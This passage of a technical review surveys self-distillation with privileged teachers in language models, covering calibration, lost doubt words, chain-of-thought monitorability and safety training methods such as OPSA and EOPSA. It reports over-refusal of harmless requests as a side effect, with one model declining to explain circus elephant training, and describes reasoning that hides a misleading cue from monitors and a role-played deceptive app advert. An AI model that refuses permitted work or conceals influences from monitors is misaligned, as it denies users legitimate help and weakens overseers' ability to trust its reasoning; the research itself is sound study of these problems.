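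Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, code, science and medicine, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.2% before training, 65.2% with the partial teacher, 67.9% with the full teacher and 70.3% with the combination. The average number of shortcuts during training fell from 13 to 7.5, and the number at the end fell from 23 to 18.

The mathematics results are weaker than they look. The reported scores of 74.6% on MATH500 and 57.5% on AMC23 match those for different settings, $\lambda=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.6$ respectively. With $\lambda=0.6$ for both, the MATH500 score falls to 71.6%, almost the same as the full teacher's 71.0%. On AMC23, the method beats the full teacher by one question out of 40. The method also needs two teacher evaluations for each answer, and the partial teacher still has half a solution that the student lacks.

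### Showing the reference answer only to the critic

A reference answer can also be given to a critic, which rates the student's output instead of predicting what an informed model would write. The student then has no averaged teacher to imitate. Ebi and colleagues' result implies that the policy gradient remains correct on average if the critic is accurate and also receives the history.

In the example of the string of identical digits, suppose there are three digits and the student chooses at random. An accurate critic estimates a success probability of 1/4 after the first digit. The estimate rises to 1/2 if the second digit matches the first and falls to 0 if it does not. Repeating the digit therefore has an advantage of 1/4 and changing it has an advantage of −1/4, so the student learns to repeat the first digit, a rule the perfect teacher could not teach it.

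The remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR* gives the teacher a role closer to a critic's. As *CEPO* explains, the method keeps GRPO's advantage $A$ for the whole answer but multiplies it at each token by a factor based on

$$w=\left(\frac{\pi_T(a\mid h,z)}{\pi_S(a\mid h)}\right)^{\operatorname{sign}(A)}$$

Tokens in a correct answer get more credit if the informed teacher assigns them a higher probability than the student does, and tokens in a wrong answer get more blame if the teacher assigns them a lower one. The method limits how far the factor that scales each token's update can move from 1, so the teacher can change the size of an update but not its direction. But these factors do not generally average out to each token's true advantage, so the guarantee for an accurate critic does not apply.

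In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that could read reference answers hidden from the agent. The agent worked with a simulated person on programming and web design over several turns. The person's first request left out details that the agent had to ask about. The critic rated possible replies at each turn, and the agent learned to prefer the higher-rated ones. This improved success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn training methods.

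The guarantee for privileged critics depends on the size of each advantage, which learning from preferences discards. In the two-door example, a critic that sees the hazard would rank opening the safe door first, looking second and opening the other door last. Looking would therefore rank above opening the left door in half of the episodes and below it in the other half. An agent that learned only from these rankings would have no reason to look, even though looking first is worth 54 points more than guessing.

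## Effects on expressed uncertainty and calibration

A teacher model that has read the worked solution to a problem has little need for words like "wait" or "maybe". A student model without the solution may need them, because they often come just before it checks a step or tries another approach. If the student learns to write as confidently as the teacher, it can also stop checking its work. Similarly, a self-driving car trained to imitate an expert that can see behind parked vans can learn to pass them too fast.

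The doubt a model expresses in its text is different from its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model can write "maybe" on every line and still end by stating 100% confidence. Neither expressed doubt nor calibration measures whether the written reasoning reveals what determined the answer.

### Four levels of teacher information

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how hesitation changes with the teacher's information. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts. The model answered them with four levels of help, and the researchers counted ten words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. The last column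 divides their counts by the length of the response:

| What the model read besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution, without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
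| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of doubt words fell by 95% from the first row of the table to the last. Much of that drop came from shorter responses, but the rate of doubt words relative to response length also fell by two thirds. Giving the teacher the write-up raised its accuracy from 30% to 78% with little effect on hesitation, probably because the model still had to work out most of the steps. A teacher can therefore have very useful information and still express doubt.

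The doubt words at least partly reflect uncertainty in the model's predictions. Kim and colleagues also measured entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Without the solution, entropy averaged 0.385 over all tokens and 1.34 at the doubt words. With the full solution, the overall average fell to 0.218. When the informed model scored a student's text, the two models' predictions differed 1.9 to 6.8 times as much at doubt words as at an average token, so the training signal from self-distillation is especially strong at these words.

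### Correct answers that teach worse reasoning

To find out whether the lost hesitation mattered, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 correct responses. The model had written one set without help, at about 12,000 tokens each, and the other with the full solution in view, at about 2,000. These are the resulting scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
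|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The guided responses were all correct, but their approach works only when the solution is already available. They were also about one-sixth as long, so the student learned to reason less as well as to express less doubt. This comparison cannot separate the two effects.

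The loss also appeared when the student wrote its own training answers. Kim and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO, whose teacher saw a correct solution. Both methods trained on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0% and its AMC23 score from 89.3% to 91.1%. SDPO with full solutions lowered them by about 40% and 15%, though the paper doesn't say whether these are relative losses or percentage points. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller, but the student still scored lower than it had before training.

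One AIME24 problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. Read as numbers, the two rows must add up to 999 and the three columns to 99. The SDPO-trained model found that the digits in each column sum to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10, and answered 1,000. It never applied the second condition, which requires the top row's digits to sum to 8. The GRPO-trained model checked several times for constraints it had missed and gave the correct answer of 45.

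A model can express less doubt while staying about as accurate. In Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, GRPO and SDPO both reduced the number of doubt words. Accuracy stayed roughly stable under GRPO, but SDPO removed more of these words and lowered performance by 12.1%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, SDPO lowered performance by 45.9%.

### Penalising doubt directly

Kim and colleagues then tested whether suppressing doubt could itself cause a loss. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, without a privileged teacher, but changed the advantage $A$ of every doubt word to

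$$\tilde A=\min(A,\,-0.5)$$

Training discouraged words that express doubt, such as "wait", even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the damage. It does not show that the words themselves improve reasoning, since discouraging "wait" also discourages the check that would have followed it.

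Three attempted remedies did not prevent the student's decline. Asking the informed teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised its count from 8.8 to 31.4 doubt words per response, far below the 182.5 in unguided responses, and the student still got much worse. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline. Updating the teacher slowly along with the student made the decline worse, because the teacher became more confident as the student did.

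These results seem to conflict with OPSD's early gains in mathematics, which often came from pairing a teacher that had thinking mode on with a student that had it off. When Kim and colleagues tried this setup with Qwen3-1.7B, the student at first wrote longer answers and performed better, but its performance then declined. When both had thinking mode on, the student's performance declined throughout.

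### Why chemistry improved while mathematics worsened

In chemistry, SDPO shortened answers and raised accuracy faster than GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the variety of problems the model has to handle. The chemistry data has 2,400 questions of six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. A model that has practised one type hundreds of times can skip much of its deliberation. In mathematics, the training set is much more varied, and the tests use competition problems from outside it.

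Chemistry and mathematics differ in other ways, so the researchers also varied coverage within mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1 to 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while shortening responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, SDPO fell behind GRPO even on the training problems.

On unfamiliar problems, however, SDPO reduced performance most when the training set was smallest, and even training on the full set left the model performing worse than before. A narrow training set therefore allows high scores on familiar problems despite a loss of general reasoning. The chemistry results could involve a similar trade-off, but finding out would require testing those models on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

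### Limiting the pull of a confident teacher

Later work has avoided the loss while keeping the full solution in the teacher's prompt. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, found that forward KL produces its largest updates where the teacher and student overlap least. There the teacher may be sure of a token that the student considers unlikely. Their method, GeoSD, replaces the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger divergence

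$$D_H(p,q)=1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $i$. Forward KL weights the pull toward a token by $q_i$, whereas this loss weights it by $\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, apart from a constant. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.01, the weights are 0.9 and 0.09. If the student already gives it 0.4, the second weight rises to 0.6. A further term penalises movement away from a recent copy of the student, and the optimiser takes account of how each parameter change would affect the student's predictions.

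These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B on new problems from the training source and on four other mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Training source | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| GRPO | 80.9 | 53.6 |
| Self-distillation with forward KL | 84.1 | 43.8 |
| Self-distillation with Jensen–Shannon divergence | 80.7 | 51.8 |
| GeoSD | 82.7 | 60.5 |

Across three model families, GeoSD gained 5.7 to 8.6 points on the other benchmarks. It also improved steadily as the teacher received more of the solution, so richer information isn't necessarily harmful. The Jensen–Shannon version, which compares the teacher's and student's probabilities with their average, lost only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues used the same divergence in SDPO and found much larger drops, so other training settings must matter too.

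Jukić and Titov also used agreement between repeated attempts at a problem as a measure of confidence that does not depend on the model's wording. Among problems where more than 60% of attempts agreed, stronger agreement went with lower accuracy after forward-KL training. The most common answer was right 53% of the time at the lowest level of agreement and 43% at the highest. With GeoSD, accuracy rose with agreement, from 60% to 89%.

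The choice of privileged text affects how far a student drifts from its original behaviour. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) compares demonstrations, feedback and rephrased questions from three sources. Changing the type of text altered the drift per token by a median factor of 7.2, compared with 1.4 for changing its source. More drift was not consistently associated with higher or lower accuracy, and each condition had only one training run.

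### Three propositions about confidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied calibration by asking models to end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the student answers question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the probability of success given the privileged information $z$ as well. A calibrated student states $\mu(x)$. The paper proves three propositions about what happens when it learns from the teacher instead:

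1. **Information gap.** If $z$ helps predict success beyond what $x$ shows, no rule based on $x$ alone can reproduce $\mu_T(x,z)$. The prediction with the smallest squared error is $\mathbb E[\mu_T(x,z)\mid x]=\mu(x)$, and the error that remains is the average variance of $\mu_T$ given $x$.
2. **Entropy collapse.** The teacher's answers $a$ are less varied than answers based on the question alone: $H(a\mid x,z)=H(a\mid x)-I(a;z\mid x)$, where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. Zhang and colleagues argue that matching the teacher with reverse KL then makes the student too certain.
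3. **Optimism bias.** Designers choose privileged information that helps. If it raises the chance of success on some questions and lowers it on none, then $\mathbb E[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)]>0$, and the teacher's confidence is too high for the student.

Suppose a student answers a question correctly half the time. Half of the possible hints raise the chance of success to 0.9, and the others lower it to 0.1. A student that cannot see the hint matches the teacher best by stating a confidence of 0.5, which is calibrated. If the designer uses only the helpful hints, the student matches the teacher best by stating 0.9, which is 0.4 too high.

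The second proposition proves that the teacher is less uncertain, but not that the student must become less uncertain. In the two-door example, the student that best matches an almost certain teacher, under either direction of KL, still gives each door a probability of one half. The third proposition also does not cover one possibility in on-policy training. The teacher scores the stated confidence with the student's answer already in its context, so a good teacher could favour a low number when the answer is wrong. In the experiments, however, the demonstrations in the teacher's prompt typically came with a stated confidence near 1.0, which would push the student towards overconfidence more directly.

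### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues tested SDPO and Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a similar method whose teacher reads a demonstration. The tasks were chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. Each cell gives the average stated confidence, followed by its difference from accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDPO |
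|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7% (+58.7) | 97.2% (+48.1) | 93.5% (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (+32.4) | 99.6% (+32.0) | 97.3% (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1% (+49.3) | 88.2% (+43.0) | 94.9% (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (+36.7) | 98.1% (+30.5) | 98.5% (+30.5) |

In the paper's own figures, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed under both methods, although the paper describes self-distillation as widening it. Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more. The models were already severely overconfident before training and remained overconfident after it.

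Models can also be poorly calibrated without a privileged teacher. Expected calibration error, a standard measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, which has no such teacher, had an error of 0.169 on chemistry and 0.304 on tool use, compared with 0.157 and 0.298 with SDPO. With Olmo, GRPO's error was higher than SDPO's on chemistry and lower on tool use.

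Self-distillation sometimes made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT reduced this from 39.6% to 8.5%, because the model stated nearly the same confidence every time. The measure also fell for Olmo on chemistry, but it rose in the other two comparisons.

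### Calibration-aware distillation

The remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), takes the student's confidence target from its own success rate:

1. The student answers a question several times without privileged information, usually eight.
2. A program checks the answers. If six of the eight are correct, the target confidence is 0.75.
3. The program writes 0.75 in place of the stated confidence, both in the student's training answer and in the teacher's prompt.
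4. Distillation then proceeds as usual.

SDPO already generates several answers per question, so CaOPD can reuse them. The deployed model needs to answer only once. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with ordinary SDPO:

| Model and task | SDPO accuracy | CaOPD accuracy | SDPO calibration error | CaOPD calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 80.6% | 80.3% | 0.157 | 0.141 |
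| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 66.2% | 70.9% | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 63.0% | 64.0% | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.0% | 67.6% | 0.314 | 0.180 |

With CaOPD, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, and calibration error fell in every row. Reinforcement learning methods that penalise miscalibration can reach similar calibration errors but often lose accuracy. For example, RLCR had an error of 0.143 on chemistry with Qwen3-8B, but its accuracy was only 65.8%. CaOPD also reduced calibration error on a new task. After training with SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.599 on chemistry, compared with 0.358 when CaOPD supplied the confidence targets.

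CaOPD only partly corrects the miscalibration. Olmo's confidence on chemistry still exceeded its accuracy by 22.7 points after SDPO with CaOPD, while Qwen3-8B became underconfident by 11.8 points after SDFT with CaOPD. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's gap was −0.7 points after SDFT with CaOPD because overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others, but its calibration error was still 0.228.

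The target is also the same for every answer to a question. If the student solves a problem six times out of eight, CaOPD teaches it to state 0.75 after wrong attempts as well as right ones. CaOPD also does not remedy the loss that Kim and colleagues found, because it leaves the distillation of the reasoning unchanged. A model could learn to state an accurate 40% after a page of reasoning that contains no hedges such as "maybe".

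### Shorter reasoning and human oversight

People may read a model's reasoning to predict its behaviour or to detect an improper influence on an answer. Losing doubt words matters for these purposes only if the lost text contained relevant evidence. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to reason more briefly, with three kinds of length limit or reward. They used no privileged teacher, so their results apply to self-distillation only by analogy.

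Their measure of faithfulness is how much the reasoning helps another model predict the answers to similar questions. If the predictor is right with probability $a_0$ without the reasoning and $a_1$ with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

Raising the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 72% would thus give a score of 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent, which no explanation can make up for. In one diabetes task, Olmo3-7B's reasoning still named blood glucose as the main factor after training, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. The share of its repeated answers that matched its usual answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Shortening the reasoning did not always reduce faithfulness. One method cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score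 from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, which is whether another model that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. Monitors could still detect when a model had adjusted its answer to a user's views, even after training had shortened the reasoning by up to 70%. But on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis, the monitorability score (maximum 1) fell by more than 0.2 for all three models under the tightest length limit. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the cue in 40% of the responses that followed it, compared with 6% before training.

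### Teaching a model to state what influenced it

A privileged prompt can also make reasoning more informative. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen copy of a model private guidance telling it to explain how a hint, new evidence or pressure in the prompt affected its decision. In one method, the copy wrote complete responses, and a student model learned to reproduce them without the guidance. In the other, the student wrote the responses and the copy scored the reasoning. The student's target mixed the copy's predictions with and without the guidance, and training did not use the final answer.

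Measuring the result is difficult because a model that follows a hint might have given the same answer without it. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be how often the suggested answer occurs with and without the hint, let $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$, and let $d$ be how often the monitor reports an influence when that answer occurs with the hint. The share of answers truly caused by the hint that the monitor detects, $r$, then satisfies

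$$\max\left\{0,\frac{d+R-1}{R}\right\}\le r\le\min\left\{1,\frac dR\right\}$$

With $p_1=0.8$, $p_0=0.2$ and $d=0.6$, the true detection rate could be between 47% and 80%. To get a score from each bound, Fu and colleagues multiplied it by the fraction of cases without the suggested answer in which the monitor correctly reported no influence.

The tests covered both methods on three models with three monitors each, for 18 comparisons. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 18, by between 0.01 and 19.5 points out of 100. The score based on the lower bound rose in 17, by up to 14 points, and fell by 0.2 in the other. A teacher with a solution in its prompt can skip the explanation, whereas this guidance includes an instruction to write one, so the effect on readers depends on what the privileged text leads the teacher to do.

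More readable reasoning does not imply better behaviour. In one example, a model plays the manager of a privacy app that secretly collects data, and finds out that it could miss a promotion if it advertises the app honestly. Before training, its reasoning rejected deception, but its answer advertised privacy. After training with either method, it gave the same deceptive answer but linked it to the pressure for downloads. The three monitors detected the influence in all 12 of their judgments, up from 1 of 12 before training. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning became a more faithful account of how the model decides, and they did not test models instructed to conceal an influence.

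## Training safe behaviour with instructions the deployed model does not see

A written safety instruction can serve as privileged information. The teacher is a copy of the student with the instruction in its prompt, and the student learns to answer as the teacher does without the instruction. After training, the behaviour comes from the model's weights, so prompts no longer need to include the instruction.

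Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this idea in 2021 and called it context distillation. They wrote a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as with it, by minimising a KL divergence.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, also teaches a model to reason about safety rules. A model with a safety policy in its prompt wrote out how the policy applied to a request, then answered. A judge model that could read the policy selected good examples, and the student learned to reproduce them without the policy in its prompt. The judge later used the policy to give rewards in reinforcement learning, where it was still hidden from the student.

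### A rule is easier to learn than a label

A fixed instruction is easier to transfer than a hidden fact because it is the same for every prompt. In Feng and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss that no student can remove is a mutual information term. This term is zero for a fixed instruction, so a capable enough student can match the teacher exactly.

Many methods, however, give the teacher one instruction for harmful requests and a different one, or none, for harmless requests. The instruction therefore reveals to the teacher whether a request is labelled harmful, while the student has to infer this from the request itself. The wording usually makes the label clear, but suppose that 30% of training requests with a certain wording are labelled harmful, and that the teacher always refuses those and answers the rest. The student that best matches the teacher refuses requests with that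 wording at random, 30% of the time, however serious the harm from a wrong answer would be. Asking why the user needs the information might be better, but a teacher given the label never demonstrates this.

### ThinkSafe

Lee, Park and colleagues use an instruction to build a fixed training set in *ThinkSafe* (2026):

1. A frozen copy of the student reads each harmful request after an instruction that calls it harmful and asks for a refusal. It answers harmless requests without any instruction.
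2. A classifier called Llama Guard 3 discards the answers it considers unsafe.
3. The student learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without the instruction.

The method needs the instruction. Without it, the filter mostly kept requests that the model already handled safely. To measure the effect, the researchers averaged harmful-answer rates and the rate of refusing harmless requests, so a lower score is better. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the average was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training without the instruction and 4.5% after training with it.

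The reasoning in the refusals often mattered too. Removing it raised the average from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but slightly lowered the average for Qwen3-0.6B.

### How OPSA works

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that training on fixed examples corrects the model in the wrong places. They compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given safety instructions, using 500 of the model's own answers to harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens, where an answer starts to comply or refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning gives these tokens no more weight than any others.

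Their method, OPSA, applies on-policy self-distillation instead. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k\in\{h,b\}}\;\sum_{x\in\mathcal Q_k}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_n D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c_k,x,y_{<n}),\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)$$

where $\mathcal Q_h$ contains the harmful requests, $\mathcal Q_b$ the benign ones, and $c_h$ and $c_b$ are the corresponding instructions. In the main experiments, $D$ is the average of forward and reverse KL. Forward KL alone lowered the smallest model's rate of harmful answers from 15.4% to 11.8%, but raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from 6.4% to 10.3%.

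The instruction $c_h$ states that the request is harmful and that the teacher's "only allowed action is to refuse". It also forbids partial help, academic discussion and safer alternatives. The instruction $c_b$ states that the request is safe and forbids refusals and disclaimers.

To find a good $c_h$, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 versions that varied in strength, length, framing, detail and style of refusal. They ranked the versions by flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. If the model answers 80 of 100 requests unsafely and the instruction makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%. Measuring the flip rate requires no training. For Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen instruction had a flip rate of 77.5%, compared with 11% for an instruction of one mild sentence.

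Fu and colleagues then trained three small models with three of the instructions. Instructions with higher flip rates always led to fewer harmful answers. They report no corresponding increase in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but their detailed results show one. On harmless requests from the WildJailbreak collection, Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate was 0.3% after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% with the strongest. The flip rate counts only harmful requests, so it cannot measure over-refusal.

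### Results on five models

The main experiments compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on the same source of requests. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. Reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
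| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

On average, OPSA's rate of harmful answers was 4.7 points lower than ThinkSafe's, its over-refusal rate was 2.9 points lower and its reasoning score was 3.0 points higher. Both methods made every model refuse more harmless requests than before. OPSA's reasoning scores fell below the original model's in three of the five cases. Qwen3-8B's reasoning gain came entirely from programming, as its mathematics and science scores fell slightly.

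The researchers chose the instruction using HarmBench, which is also one of the three tests of harmful answers. For both methods, they kept the checkpoint with the best safety score on the test benchmarks. The absolute results are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

Adversarial prompts also had a lower average success rate against OPSA than against ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons. OPSA's advantage was most consistent against attacks that interfere with the start of an answer. It was weaker against attacks that keep revising a prompt in response to the model's replies, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

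On-policy training may not justify its extra computing time. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with their own version of on-policy self-distillation, which took 37.2 hours, and with ThinkSafe, which took about 3, including data generation. On-policy self-distillation scored 28.9% on their combined safety measure, where lower is better, and 45.7% on reasoning, compared with 29.7% and 44.0% for ThinkSafe. Adding a KL penalty to ThinkSafe, to preserve the model's answers to harmless requests, improved its scores to 26.4% and 45.5% and took less than half an hour more. However, the on-policy version used a simple refusal instruction, and Fu and colleagues argue that such instructions are often too weak for on-policy training.

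### EOPSA's shorter answers and fewer tokens

A teacher has less influence once the student is well into a harmful answer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a teacher that had safety instructions continue answers that an untrained student had begun. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety. Scoring the later tokens therefore trains the student on corrections that often do not work.

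EOPSA initially limits the student's answers to 128 tokens. Every 50 training steps, it measures how often the teacher can still rescue an answer, and sets the limit to the longest of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens at which the rate is at least 75%. In the paper's example, the limit rose to 1,024 after 50 steps.

The method also skips most of the remaining tokens, because an instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. At each position, EOPSA compares the student's most likely next token with the teacher's. It trains only where the pair suggests a turn towards refusal (such as "Then" becoming "But"), a closer look at the request's purpose, or a mention of risk. It identifies these pairs using word lists that another language model prepares in advance. About 2% of the tokens remain, or roughly seven per answer for Qwen3-1.7B.

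The choice of tokens matters as well as their number. With the same 2% budget and answers limited to 128 tokens, random selection produced safe answers to 80.4% of harmful requests. Selecting the tokens with the largest KL divergence gave 85.3%, and the word lists gave 90.0%.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the competing methods with their official code. Each cell gives the percentage before training, then after ThinkSafe, OPSA and EOPSA:

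| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 / 79.5 / 88.7 / 91.2 | 0.2 / 2.6 / 10.6 / 6.2 | 62.8 / 60.3 / 59.9 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 / 93.0 / 96.7 / 98.1 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 6.4 / 6.2 | 74.7 / 74.1 / 73.6 / 74.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.2 / 70.4 / 93.4 / 96.1 | 1.4 / 4.2 / 12.6 / 14.6 | 66.7 / 64.8 / 65.7 / 66.7 |

OPSA was again safer than ThinkSafe, but it refused more harmless requests on all three models and had lower reasoning scores on two. Its safety advantage is therefore better supported than its other advantages. The tests differed from those of Fu and colleagues, who had also strengthened ThinkSafe by training all of the model's parameters, whereas the original version trains only a small set of added parameters.

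EOPSA had the highest safety score on every model, though it still refused more harmless requests than ThinkSafe. Its experiments also went beyond 8 billion parameters, the largest model size in the OPSA experiments. On Qwen3-32B, the share of safe answers rose from 74.0% to 99.7% and over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 7.4%, while the reasoning score changed by about a third of a point. This model is still much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

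Fu and colleagues suggest periodically updating OPSA's frozen teacher as the student improves. Liu and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary self-distillation, without their token filter or length limit. Safe answers rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but reasoning scores fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

### SafeSteer replaces the instruction

A teacher can also have privileged guidance that is not text. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Adding this difference to the activations at one layer produces a teacher that refuses almost everything.

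The student trains on only 100 harmful requests, with a reverse KL loss that covers 50 tokens, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The algorithm picks the tokens that the change in activations makes much more likely. Restricting the loss to these tokens helps keep the student from learning the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests. When the loss covered the whole vocabulary, scores in mathematics and programming fell on all four models tested.

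For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful-answer rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B it hardly changed, from 3.8% to 3.5%. Li and colleagues also found that their teacher was more reliable than one with a safety prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, their teacher gave harmful answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the safety-prompted one. But a teacher that refuses everything would score perfectly on this test. The student still did well on ordinary instructions, but the main tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

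### Latent safety and automated judges

These methods draw out safe behaviour that the model can already produce. If a model does not recognise a danger even with the instruction in its prompt, the copy that sees the instruction provides no safe behaviour to learn from. The papers on ThinkSafe, OPSA and SafeSteer all acknowledge this limit. It may explain why R1-Distill-1.5B still gave harmful answers to 32% of harmful requests after OPSA, since the chosen instruction had a flip rate of only 54% on that model.

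The results also depend heavily on automated judges. Llama Guard 3 selects ThinkSafe's training examples, rates OPSA's candidate instructions and grades the answers of both trained models. If it classifies some kinds of harmful answer as safe, training can encourage those answers and the test will miss them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and advise interpreting their harmfulness figures relative to the classifier. Their adversarial tests used a different judge, but it was given only the final answers, not the reasoning. Liu and colleagues had three people check 600 of the token pairs that EOPSA sorts. The word lists matched the majority's judgement of whether a pair was relevant to safety 95% of the time, but this does not test whether whole answers were safe.

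### Copying a flawed instruction

A student can also learn an instruction's unwanted effects. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a constitution, a written set of safety principles, and distilled the teacher's behaviour into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text. Automated judges compared the trained model's answers with the original's, so a score of 50% means no change. The trained model scored 64.5% on safety but 25.0% on helpfulness. For example, when asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and criticised them as abusive, while the trained model declined to explain them.

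The constitution had made the teacher brief and overcautious, and the student copied this. The student's answers shared few words with the constitution, so it had not simply memorised the text. Using reference answers as the privileged information worked even worse, with scores of 44.7% for safety and 14.4% for helpfulness. This fits the argument that general rules transfer more easily than specific answers.

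Wen and colleagues correct the teacher before distilling from it. They train it, with the constitution in its prompt, on the original model's answers to ordinary requests and on safe answers from stronger models that have been rewritten in the original model's style. The student distilled from this teacher scored 77.8% on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness, compared with 59.6% and 56.5% for fine-tuning without distillation.

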